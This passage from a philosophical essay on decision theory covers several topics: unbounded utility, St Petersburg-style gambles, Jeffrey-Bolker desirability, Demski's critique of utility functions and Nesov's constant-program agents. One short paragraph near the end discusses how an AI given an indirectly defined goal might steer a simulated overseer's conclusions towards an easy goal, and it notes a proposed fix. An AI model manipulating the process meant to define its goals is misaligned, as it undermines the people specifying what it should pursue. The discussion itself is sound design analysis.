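Meacham regards the distribution claim as close to undeniable. If a person cares only about money, they need to know how likely an act is to leave them with each amount, and he finds it hard to see how the mechanism that produces the money, or the person's earlier plans, could affect how well the act serves that aim. The philosopher Nicholas Smith explicitly rejects the distribution claim, and Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne also suggest abandoning it.

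Part of their case rests on double-or-nothing bets. Someone might be offered a gamble X, either alone or followed by a fair coin toss that doubles the winnings or wipes them out. Whatever X pays, the toss is a bet at even odds, so it seems that taking it should always be permissible, even though it changes the probability distribution of the winnings.

| payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
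| X | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| X, then double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The package with the extra bet has the same distribution as X, except that a half chance of 2 has become a half chance of 0. X therefore stochastically dominates the package, and someone whose preferences depend only on probability distributions must refuse the extra bet, even though it would be fair for any particular amount X could have paid. Someone who keeps the rule that the values of gambles add up can treat the bet as fair. If a second package wins when the first loses, the two together always pay 2X, so this person can value each package the same as X.

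Meacham answers that the principle of accepting fair bets at every stake needs some restriction, whatever one thinks of distributions. Someone who starts with 1 for certain and plays double or nothing ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending with 1,024 and otherwise gets nothing, which is still a fair exchange for the original 1. But someone who plays forever will, with probability 1, end up with nothing, so an endless series of fair exchanges turns 1 into 0. He concludes that the principle holds only for finitely many replacements, and that adding the extra bet to X exceeds this limit because it replaces infinitely many outcomes at once.

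The two cases differ somewhat because the player in the endless game bets the same stake repeatedly, while the single toss after X replaces each possible prize just once. Someone could allow one fair replacement of every original outcome and still refuse the endless game. So Meacham's example shows that the principle needs some limit, but not that the limit must exclude the bet on X.

### Comparing acts state by state

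Mark Colyvan's theory of relative expectations, published in 2008, puts the connection between states and outcomes to use. Instead of working out the expected utility of each act and then subtracting, one subtracts first, within each state, and then averages the differences:

relative expectation of A over B = sum over all states of P(state) × (utility of A in that state − utility of B in that state)

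If the sum is the same in any order, its sign determines which act is better. Colyvan's example is the Petrograd game, a version of the St Petersburg game that pays 1 more. If both games use the same tosses, the difference is 1 in every state, so the relative expectation is 1.

This departs from the distribution claim less than it might seem to, because Colyvan's rule never prefers one of two acts that have the same distribution. If we cap all gains at t and all losses at −t, two such acts have the same expected value, so the average difference between them is 0. A cap never widens the gap between two payoffs, so if the uncapped differences have a definite average, the capped average must approach it as t rises. The capped average is 0 for every t, so the relative expectation is 0 as well. For X and Y, the differences have no definite average, so the rule leaves the pair unranked.

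The Altadena game beats the Pasadena game by 1 when both use the same coin. If each has its own coin, the probability distributions are unchanged, but the differences between payoffs now include unlimited gains and losses, and their sum has no definite value. The comparison therefore depends on more than the distributions. Meacham thinks this is a clear failure, since Altadena should be better whichever coins are used. Colyvan and Hájek suggested pairing states that have equal probability, so that heads on one coin lines up with heads on the other. But no such pairing exists if one coin is very slightly biased, and such a small change in the odds should not remove Altadena's advantage.

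Relative expectations also require the states to have the same probabilities under both acts. In an example from Meacham, someone can bet 1 or 2 on the toss of a friend's coin. If they make the larger bet, the friend will use a coin that gives the bettor a 2/3 chance of winning instead of a fair one. The larger bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the smaller one 0, so ordinary expected utility theory favors the larger bet. Colyvan's formula doesn't apply because the coin's odds depend on the bet.

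Meacham's own theory orders the outcomes of each act from worst to best. It compares the worst tenth of one act with the worst tenth of the other, then the next tenth, and so on, and repeats this with finer and finer slices. The larger bet is then 2/3 better, and Altadena is 1 better whichever coins are used. The theory ignores which state produced which outcome, so it restores the distribution claim and stochastic dominance, and forbids double or nothing on X.

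### Milk when the rest of the universe has no expected value

Relative expectations do have one striking success, in an extreme case where expected value fails to rank options. Wilkinson describes this case in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. If the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, someone who simply adds up value and follows expected value alone must conclude that no real option, including going out for milk, is ever better than any other.

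Suppose having milk adds 1 to the value of the world and not having it adds nothing. Suppose also that the value of everything else in the universe follows the payoffs of the Pasadena game.

| probability of state | world without milk | world with milk | difference | probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 1 | 1/8 |
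| 1/16 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … | 1 | … |
| all | undefined | undefined | | 1 |

Neither world column has an expected value, but milk is worth exactly 1 more than no milk. The same thing happens with the two shops from the beginning, where walking to the supermarket was worth 7.2 and walking to the corner shop 6.8. If we add the same background to both, one whose expected value is undefined, it cancels in every state and the supermarket is still 0.4 better.

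Tarsney separates an option's payoff from its background in the same way, and gives the example of a young person choosing a fund for their retirement savings. They care about their total wealth at 65, which is the value of the shares they buy now plus the value of everything else they will own by then. They can compare funds without knowing how much everything else will be worth.

But the cancellation depends on the background being the same in each state whichever option the person takes. In the earlier example, a stranger might offer a St Petersburg gamble to someone on their way to buy milk. If the person would meet the same stranger on either walk, and the coin would land the same way, the gamble cancels and the supermarket is 0.4 better. If each route has a different stranger with a different coin, the differences between the two walks are unlimited in both directions, and the relative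 expectation is undefined. An ordinary errand could raise the same problem, because someone who goes out for milk may hold up a car for a few seconds, and over centuries the delay may affect who is born. Within a given state, the rest of the universe would then depend on which option the person took.

It is better to look only at distributions when going out for milk changes what happens elsewhere but not how likely each level of background value is. Going out then stochastically dominates staying in, because it adds 1 to a background value whose probabilities are unchanged. If going out also changes those probabilities, neither argument applies as it stands.

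### Giving up probabilities

Colyvan uses more than the probability distribution but still needs a probability for every state. Christiano suggests that people committed to unbounded utility should stop ranking lotteries, which is more drastic because it also means giving up probabilities as a way to represent uncertainty.

His reason is that violating weak dominance takes away the point of having probabilities. If a mixture of lotteries that are each better than X can be worse than X, he thinks a person may still talk about probability distributions but is no longer really using them to decide anything. He also thinks less is lost than one might expect, because people choose between uncertain situations, never between lotteries as such. A lottery is one way to describe what they are unsure of. Someone can be unsure whether the universe contains 10^20 people or 10^30, and can prefer one course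 of action, without having any attitude to a mixture of universes in stated proportions.

This would remove the contradictions, because a person without preferences over lotteries can treat the two machines that deliver 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on as different situations, and dislike one and like the other.

Christiano does not hold this view. He thinks it isn't obvious that uncertainty must take the form of probabilities, or that preferences must depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, but he finds bounded utility much more appealing than the alternatives. He also accepts that when there are finitely many outcomes, coherent preferences can be written as probabilities and utilities. Any replacement for probabilities should therefore agree with ordinary decision theory about the choice of shop, and differ from it only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Soares's idea that utility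 is a single number rather than a function of worlds doesn't provide such a replacement because, as Christiano replied, one must still explain how that number depends on what a person is unsure about.

In a less radical version of the proposal, a person could still use probabilities to learn from evidence and predict what they will see, but deny that these probabilities determine which situation they prefer. The proofs do not concern learning, so they do not rule out this use. The probability distribution would still describe the person's beliefs, but what else their preferences depend on would remain an open question.

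### Sequences of finite distributions

One of Christiano's readers suggested an answer in which a belief is a convergent infinite sequence of distributions, each with finitely many outcomes. For the St Petersburg gamble, the sequence could be the game stopped after one toss, after two tosses, after three and so on, with nothing paid if no head has appeared. The version stopped after ten tosses differs from every later version by at most 1/1,024 in the probability it gives any event. The probabilities therefore converge quickly, but the expected utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit.

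Christiano saw that this could help if a person cares about the sequence as well as the distribution it approaches. The lottery with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on looked bad after an even number of outcomes and good after an odd number. One sequence could list the first two outcomes, then the first four, then the first six, while another could list the first outcome, then the first three, then the first five. Both approach the same distribution, but if they are different beliefs, a person can rank the first below the baseline and the second above it without contradiction. A sequence could also specify the order of outcomes that the Pasadena game needs to have a total.

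Christiano set two tests for this or any similar proposal. The first is to explain what in a person's state of knowledge determines one sequence rather than another. The reader's best suggestion was that people keep thinking of further possible universes, so their beliefs grow in stages. But then preferences would depend on the order in which possibilities came to mind. Two people who had read the same physics books in a different order, and agreed about the probability of every universe, could rank the same two futures in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

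The other test is whether any sensible preferences exist over these richer objects. A natural rule is the overtaking criterion, which here favours whichever sequence eventually stays ahead in expected utility. The reader was unsure how to mix two sequences, and applying this rule shows how serious that difficulty is. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two sequences above.

| expected utility | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
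|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad-ending sequence | −0.25 | −0.81 | −2.08 | −4.93 |
| good-ending sequence | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 3.62 |
| even mixture, member by member | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.65 |
| even mixture after dropping the first good-ending member | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.48 |

If the two sequences are mixed member by member, the mixture eventually becomes worse than a baseline of 0 and keeps getting worse. If the good-ending sequence instead starts from its second member, the mixture is always better than 0. Dropping the first member reverses the ranking, though it shouldn't matter, since it changes neither the distribution the sequence approaches nor any later member. A person who uses this rule therefore needs a reason to line the sequences up one way rather than the other.

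The reader came to see sequences as an ugly hack and went back to single finite distributions. Christiano did not find sequences particularly compelling either, though he thought they were worth trying for someone who wants to keep unbounded utility. He suspected that anyone who tried them would end up abandoning probability theory anyway.

Another reader, the supporter of hyperreal utilities, doubts that the search can succeed. They admit that the paradoxes make it tempting to give up on probabilities, but say that this conclusion leaves them feeling nihilistic about decisions under uncertainty, and that they would be "utterly shocked" if some totally different machinery proved satisfactory. They don't prove this prediction, but nobody in the exchange produced such machinery, and without it a person who abandons probabilities has no general method for making decisions when the possibilities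 are endless.

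## Whether belief in a universe can be separated from concern for it

Anyone who continues to use probabilities must still say what they measure. According to the separation claim, the probability a person assigns to a world and the utility they assign to it are two different facts about that person. The observer in the umbrella example could have told the two apart by offering a prize that is equally useful in any weather, but when the uncertainty is about the whole universe, there may be no prize that is equally useful in every possible universe.

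### A thousand times less likely or a thousand times less important

Suppose the universe is either small or huge. Ann thinks the huge universe is a thousand times less likely than the small one, but she cares equally about what happens in either. Ben thinks they are equally likely, but he cares a thousand times less about what happens in the huge one. Project S does 1 unit of good if the universe is small, Project H does 500 if it is huge, and each does nothing otherwise.

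| | chance of small | chance of huge | value of one unit in the huge universe | project S | project H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1000/1001 | 1/1001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.4995 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/1000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each of Ann's totals is about 1.998 times Ben's. The same ratio holds for any other project, so they always make the same choices, provided that nothing they do affects which universe exists. Ben's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a result depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. If utility can be state-dependent, we can infer only the product of probability and utility in each state from someone's choices. For example, someone with Christiano's preference, under which each life counts for less in a larger universe, can make exactly the same choices as someone who values every life equally but thinks large universes are less likely.

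Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every state. It therefore assigns both Ann and Ben a probability of 1/1001 for the huge universe, which is correct for Ann but not for Ben. Ben's choices satisfy the axioms, so they don't reveal the mistake.

Evidence doesn't help separate belief from concern either. Suppose Ann and Ben observe something that is a thousand times as likely in the huge universe as in the small one. Ann now thinks the two universes are equally likely. Ben thinks the huge one is a thousand times as likely as the small one, but still cares only a thousandth as much about it. Both now value project H 500 times as much as project S.

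One could ask Ben and Ann how likely they think a huge universe is. Ben might say that it is as likely as heads on a fair coin, and Ann would disagree. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes approaches that measure beliefs through their relations to other beliefs from approaches that use choices and preferences. Someone who counts judgments like Ben's and Ann's as evidence about belief can accept that choices reveal only the product of belief and concern, and still think the two are separate.

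### Probabilities as degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai suggests that the probability a person gives to a world and their concern for it may be the same quantity. He considers four interpretations of the probabilities a person gives to possible worlds. They could be beliefs about which single world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds the person is in, or degrees to which different worlds are real. In the fourth interpretation, all possible worlds are real, and the probabilities measure how much the person cares about each.

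He leans towards the last interpretation because all four involve arbitrary choices. The probabilities a person assigns before observing anything should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of numbers seems to contain some information. Solomonoff induction, for instance, gives different probabilities depending on which programming language the hypotheses are written in, and a person who knows nothing has no reason to favour one language. Arbitrariness seems to be a defect in a belief, whereas people are generally allowed to have arbitrary values. He also notes that decision theory uses these probabilities only by multiplying them by utilities.

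A reader objected that one could then choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Wei Dai replied that people don't have such preferences, and that the same reasoning would allow someone to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds exist, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the reader probably already cares more about worlds that follow simple laws.

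The reader was not fully satisfied, because they had tried wishful thinking when younger and it had failed. Their memories seemed to be evidence about which world they were in, and it is hard to see how a memory could be evidence about how much to care. Also, someone who learns that the universe is small does not usually conclude that huge universes never mattered.

The proposal can explain why evidence matters even if it never changes how much a person cares about each world. Wei Dai connects the proposal to updateless decision theory, in which a person chooses a rule for responding to every possible observation and evaluates the rule using their original weights. Observations still matter because the person's present action affects only the worlds in which someone makes those observations.

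This works best if all the worlds exist. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results has all of them, each in a different branch of the universe. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* defends a similar view of these branches. It argues that a person who knows that every result will occur has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, but should care about all their future selves. On this view, the probabilities in decision theory can measure how much the person cares about each branch.

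Equating belief in a universe with concern for it is harder to accept if only one universe exists. A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* asks whether someone who cares only about universes in which God exists thereby believes in God with probability 1. Such a person may act like a believer, but they can consistently say that God probably doesn't exist. They could also be wrong about whether God exists, and it would be odd to call that a mistake about what they care about.

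### Desirability without complete worlds

Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't go as far, since it keeps both probability and utility but allows some exchange between them. It assigns both to propositions, such as "the universe is huge", and Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its desirability. Ethan Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) gave conditions under which a person's preferences fit the theory.

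If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with Savage's example of an outcome, a swim with friends. Suppose "I swim and get cramp" has probability 0.02 and desirability −10, while "I swim without cramp" has probability 0.18 and desirability 10. The desirability of swimming is then (−0.2 + 1.8) / 0.2 = 8. One can split the cramp case again by whether the swimmer drowns. Bolker assumes that one can always split a proposition further, so no proposition describes a complete world and every desirability depends partly on probabilities.

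In the theories of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person must compare gambles that could never exist, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather fine if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's theory needs only a person's preferences among propositions they consider possible, with the probabilities they already give them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents this as a major advantage over Savage's theory.

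Under Bolker's main axiom, averaging, if A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. A second axiom, impartiality, provides a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than both. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every such C. Broome admits that impartiality is hard to justify without already assuming expected utility theory, though he thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same problem.

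Desirability measures how welcome a proposition would be as news, which makes the theory controversial as a guide to action. Broome imagines two selfish twins who think alike. Each can act nicely or nastily, and each does better by being nasty whatever the other does, but both do better if both are nice than if both are nasty. If one twin is nice, that is good news because the other probably is too, but it doesn't influence her. Broome therefore thinks the theory may give bad advice about what to do, but he defends it as an account of how good different prospects are.

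### Two sets of numbers for one ranking

A ranking of propositions does not determine a unique set of probabilities. Choose the zero point so that the average desirability of all the possibilities is 0. As Broome explains, we can then pick a number c and calculate

new probability = old probability × (1 + c × old desirability)

new desirability = old desirability / (1 + c × old desirability)

without changing the ranking of any propositions. We can also multiply all the new desirabilities by a positive number. The table uses c = 1/2 for two propositions, A and B, exactly one of which is true.

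| | probability | desirability | product | new probability | new desirability | new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Two people can have the same preferences but different probabilities and utilities, as long as probability times utility comes out the same. One might think A and B are equally likely, while the other thinks A is three times as likely as B but finds B worse in comparison. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences therefore don't even settle which propositions are more likely than others.

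The ranking stays the same when we divide the propositions further. Suppose that, with the old numbers, A consists of two equally likely parts with desirabilities 1.5 and 0.5, and B of two equally likely parts with desirabilities −0.5 and −1.5. Then "the better part of A or the better part of B" is as good as the worse part of A. Both have a desirability of 0.5 with the old numbers and 0.4 with the new ones.

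This exchange is much more limited than the one between Ann and Ben. The change in a proposition's probability depends only on its desirability, so two equally desirable propositions keep the same odds relative to each other. With state-dependent utility, one can change any state's probability by any factor and adjust its utility to compensate.

### When the probabilities are unique

The number c must be close enough to zero that 1 + c × desirability is positive for every proposition, because otherwise some probability would become zero or negative. This limits how far the probabilities can move. In the example, if all desirabilities lie between −1.5 and 1.5, c must lie roughly between −2/3 and 2/3, and the probability of A can be anywhere between about 1/6 and 5/6. If some very unlikely propositions have desirabilities of 1,000 and −1,000, c must lie roughly between −1/1000 and 1/1000, and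 the probability of A must lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, because any positive c fails for a bad enough proposition and any negative c fails for a good enough one. The probabilities are then unique, and only the unit and zero point of desirability can still be chosen freely. Broome thinks that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey has adequately explained what preferences like this are like. Such preferences can't have a best or worst proposition, but some preferences that lack both still allow more than one set of probabilities.

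A lower limit on utility is enough to make the probabilities non-unique, even without an upper limit. Suppose Carol values worlds in proportion to their populations and thinks the population is either 10^11, with probability 0.999, or 10^14, with probability 0.001. Dan uses the earlier formula u(N) = N / (N + 10^11), which can't exceed 1. If Dan's probability for each N is proportional to Carol's multiplied by (N + 10^11), he and Carol have the same preferences among all propositions about the population.

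| population | Carol's probability | Carol's utility | Dan's probability | Dan's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 0.999 | 10^11 | 0.666 | 0.5 |
| 10^14 | 0.001 | 10^14 | 0.334 | 0.999 |

The same conversion works for any number of population sizes, even infinitely many, as long as Carol's expected population is finite. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, Carol and Dan would differ because they'd disagree about lotteries with stated odds. In Jeffrey's theory, whether utility is bounded can depend on which of several equally good sets of numbers one uses, unless utility is unbounded in both directions.

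Bounded utility guarantees convergence, but it also means that a ranking of propositions no longer separates a person's beliefs about the universe from their concern for it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions one way to restore the separation, which is to treat judgments that one proposition is more likely than another as basic, alongside preferences. For instance, Carol and Dan would give different answers if asked whether the larger population is more likely than a one in ten chance on a fair roulette wheel.

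### St Petersburg gambles in Bolker's axioms

Utility that is unbounded both above and below gives unique probabilities, but it brings back the problem of divergent gambles. Broome explains that the St Petersburg gamble can't be constructed in the usual way in Jeffrey's theory, because the theory doesn't let us assign whatever probabilities we choose to outcomes. But a person might already believe that someone is running such a game, so it matters whether the axioms allow this belief.

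Averaging and Bolker's continuity axiom together exclude infinite values. Averaging alone excludes a proposition with the single value ∞. If B were worth ∞ and A were finite, "A or B" would also be worth ∞, but averaging requires it to be worse than B. Averaging does allow infinite hyperreal values, so continuity is needed to exclude those. Suppose we build up a proposition by adding one alternative after another without end. If the complete proposition is better than B, continuity requires the partial propositions to be better than B from some stage on. The same holds if the complete proposition is worse than B.

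Let S be the proposition that someone plays the St Petersburg game, and let Sn be the case in which the first head comes on toss n.

1. S is better than each of these cases. The desirability of "S1 or S2 or … or Sn" rises above any finite number as n increases. If S were worse than some case, continuity would require these partial propositions to be worse than that case from some stage on.
2. Let H be the proposition that someone plays and the first head comes after toss 1. S is the same as "S1 or H", and S is better than S1, so by averaging H is better than S.
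3. We can build up H from S2, S3, S4 and so on. Since H is better than S, continuity implies that "S2 or S3 or … or Sn" is better than S for some n. But by averaging it is no better than Sn, which is worse than S by step 1. This is a contradiction.

The Pasadena game is impossible for the same reason. Bolker assumes that any collection of incompatible propositions can be joined by "or", so anyone who believes in the Pasadena game must have a preference about "the first head comes on an odd toss". That proposition covers only the outcomes with gains, and its desirability would be infinite.

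Bolker's axioms therefore require utility to be integrable, as Garrabrant proposed. Jeffrey's *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) makes this explicit by describing preferences with a probability measure and an integrable utility function. Unlike Savage's theory, the axioms allow utility to be unbounded in both directions. But a person who believes in the St Petersburg gamble and values its prizes in the usual way violates one of the axioms. The axioms do not make the gamble unlikely, and such a person could reasonably reject continuity, since it concerns infinitely many alternatives, and rank the gamble above all its finite parts.

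### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's theory to criticise a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that number to any accuracy from a description of the world. Demski argues that a person can reject all three claims and still follow an orthodox version of expected utility theory. People have expectations about things they can think about, such as tables and friends, and don't need to derive those expectations from the utility of arrangements of quarks.

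His main example is a button that someone can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. To calculate the utility of a complete history, a program would look for a day when someone presses the button. If nobody ever does, the program searches forever and never returns −10. The utility function is therefore not computable, although it is easy to describe.

A person can nevertheless calculate an expected utility every day. Suppose they start by assigning probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second day, and so on.

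| days without pressing | chance of ever pressing | expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

They never have to examine an infinite history. Since pressing the button today guarantees 10, they would press it immediately.

One reviewer of the post agreed that defining preferences in terms of fundamental physics is a real problem, because a person's values would then have to change whenever physical theories did. But the reviewer thought Jeffrey's theory gives only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are expressed in and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also cited infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that addresses the problem and keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values.

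The reviewer was less convinced by the argument about computation. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate the button day by day. But the probability that the person ever presses it is the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. The daily expected utility is then just as uncomputable as the utility function. The calculation in the table was possible only because the probabilities were simple.

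Demski later said that he had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. The points were that beliefs can be defined on events without using complete worlds, that utility can be defined the same way, and that uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. He credited most of the ideas to Jeffrey. The first two points can stand even if the reviewer is right about computation, but neither determines how desirable a huge universe is. Anyone with a probability and a utility function over complete worlds can rank propositions by averaging, so people who disagree about the value of huge universes can restate their disagreement in Jeffrey's terms.

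## Utility as a single number instead of a function of worlds

Jeffrey's theory does not use complete worlds, but it still ranks many alternatives. In an exchange with Christiano, Soares suggested a more drastic idea, that "utility is a number, not a function", and Christiano replied that this was his view too. The standard picture, which Demski criticises in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, assigns a number to each possible world. On the number view, there is only one reality to evaluate, so there is only one number.

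### One number for all of reality

One of Soares's several guesses is that utility is a single number measuring how good the whole of mathematical reality is, including every universe that exists as a mathematical structure. A utility function would also have to rank alternatives in which mathematics as a whole had turned out differently. Soares already doubts the idea of a single mathematical reality, and he finds these alternatives even more dubious. If a computation produces a billion happy lives, for example, there is no consistent reality in which the same computation produces none. He suspects that utility functions will remain useful for local choices, but that the correct global theory will look quite different.

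Christiano's "most naive guess" is that the number is a sum over objects. The term "utility function" could then refer to the rule for how much each object adds. He doesn't specify the objects, which might be people, experiences or computations, and the choice affects the total. For instance, if the sum runs over distinct computations, a second identical copy of some happy people adds nothing.

Soares says he took the phrase from Christiano some years earlier. Christiano does not seem to have published it in those words before 2022, but the idea comes up in the discussion of *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012). In that essay, he tried to specify a goal for an AI by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be, roughly a simulated person with vast resources and plenty of time to think. One commenter explained that Christiano was using "utility function"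 in an unusual sense, to mean a computation that takes no input and returns a single utility value. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* instead starts from an ordinary utility function on possible worlds.

### A program with no input

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on the online forum LessWrong, had already worked out a formal model of this kind. His *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes an agent that tries to raise the output of a program that takes no input. The program's code alone determines its output, just as the expression 17 × 23 determines its own value.

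Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the program below, lightly adapted from Nesov's, the agent outputs 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both.

```
def world():
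    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return closed_box + open_box
    return closed_box
```

The programs `predictor()` and `agent()` always give the same output, although their code may look different. Neither takes any input. The agent knows the code of `world()` and decides as follows.

1. It looks for proofs of statements about what `world()` returns if `agent()` returns 1, and what it returns if `agent()` returns 2.
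2. Because the predictor always agrees with the agent, it can prove that if `agent()` returns 1, then `world()` returns 1,000,000. It can also prove that if `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns 1,000.
3. It outputs the action with the highest proven result, which is 1.

`world()` therefore returns 1,000,000. In one sense this was already settled, since the agent's decision procedure is part of the code. But the agent did not know the result beforehand, and the result depended on the agent's reasoning.

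Nesov argues that turning the agent's action into an input and holding everything else in the program fixed leads to the wrong answer, although it may seem simpler.

| | takes the closed box | takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| predictor's output held at 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| predictor's output held at 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| predictor agrees with the agent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In each of the first two rows, taking both boxes is better by 1,000. But each of those rows includes a case where the predictor's output differs from the agent's, which can't happen. Many philosophers would still take both boxes, because they think the choice can't affect a prediction someone has already made. Nesov assumes they are mistaken, so the model is less attractive to anyone who agrees with them.

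The program defines only how good the actual environment is. The agent derived the value of taking both boxes through its proofs, so nobody had to specify that value in advance. This fits Soares's suspicion that there are no alternative realities for a utility function to rank.

### Recovering a function from the number

In a sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (Nesov, 2010), the number is a constant called U, and a person's preference is the definition of U. The definition matters more than the value, because two people could both have a U of 1,000,000 even though one cares about paintings and the other about rainforests. Someone who defined U directly as the number 1,000,000 would have no reason to choose one action over another, since no action could affect U.

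Nesov allows any set of axioms that defines U, not just a program. U itself could be any mathematical structure, so the model doesn't require utility to be finite.

The sequel also shows that an agent reasoning about U still uses a function, but one from actions to utilities, which it has to work out from the definition of U. Nesov looks for a rule F that gives a utility for each possible action, such that the agent can prove that F gives U for the action it actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. He calls F the utility function and argues that it is unique as long as the agent can't derive a contradiction from any of its possible actions.

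In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly asks how good he would judge an action to be after an idealised process of reflection, rather than how good a world would be. Actions are familiar to him, but worlds are so large and complicated that he might have to become a very different person to evaluate them. Judging actions also lets him postpone saying what it means for the world to be a certain way given that he takes some action. He admits that an AI would still have to solve the practical problem of predicting what follows from its actions.

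One weakness of an indirect definition is that the AI might influence the simulated person's conclusions, as a reader of Christiano's 2012 essay worried. If the person reasons about what the AI will do, the AI could behave in whatever way would lead them to choose an easy goal. Another reader replied that the simulated process should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it. The AI could then influence the number but not its definition.

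### Actions the agent does not take

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the closed box. Then the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" is true, but only because its first half is false. In logic, a false premise implies anything, so the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a trillion dollars" is also true.

Nesov's agent avoids nonsense of this kind as long as it doesn't know what it will do. If it could prove early on that it will take both boxes, it could also prove that taking only the closed box would yield any amount. It would then take only the closed box, so the original proof would have been wrong. A consistent agent with time left to act on what it proves therefore cannot prove in advance which action it will take. Other people may be able to prove which action the agent will take, provided they don't have to act on the result.

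A proof can also make itself true. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and the first thing it proves is that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It therefore takes the $5. The proven statement is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent has chosen badly without making a logical error. *Ambient decision theory*, a short reference page on Nesov's approach, lists a post that gives an example of such a proof. One remedy, mentioned in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, is to make the agent immediately perform any action it proves it won't perform. A consistent agent can then never prove that it won't perform a given action. This blocks one route to such proofs, but it doesn't help an agent that can't prove anything useful about its options in the time available.

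### Estimating a number one cannot calculate

People can rarely prove what they need to know to make a decision. A person can't deduce from the laws of physics whether a shop has milk, let alone how good all of reality is. They have to make estimates under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that are fixed by mathematics or computation but that one has not worked out. For example, someone might not know whether a particular 200-digit number is prime.

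The model that Nesov was building on uses estimates instead of proofs. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers a list of programs that may contain copies of its own decision procedure. For each output it could give, the agent assigns probabilities to the different ways the whole list might run, then gives the output with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai's utility function covers every imaginable combination of runs, but only one combination is mathematically possible, because the programs' code determines how they run. The utility of that combination corresponds to Soares's number. The agent gives some probability to the other combinations only because it can't work out that they are impossible.

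Wei Dai assumed that maximising expected utility is the right response to uncertainty about mathematics, and called this "a temporary placeholder". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still make this assumption in *Understanding Trust*, which studies when agents would keep their own way of making decisions over time. Their agents maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. They also explain that researchers moved away from relying on proofs because an agent that must prove its actions will meet some standard is restricted by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Agents that reason with probabilities do not have this problem.

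Any such theory has to agree with ordinary decision theory about simple choices, and this one does for the two shops. Suppose a program determines both which shops have milk and how good the result is, and the person can't trace its workings. With the same probabilities and utilities as before, the expected outputs are again 6.8 for the corner shop and 7.2 for the supermarket. The chance of finding milk is now the chance that a fixed calculation gives a particular answer. One of Nesov's readers proposed treating all randomness in nature this way, as the result of calculations that nobody has the computing power to carry out.

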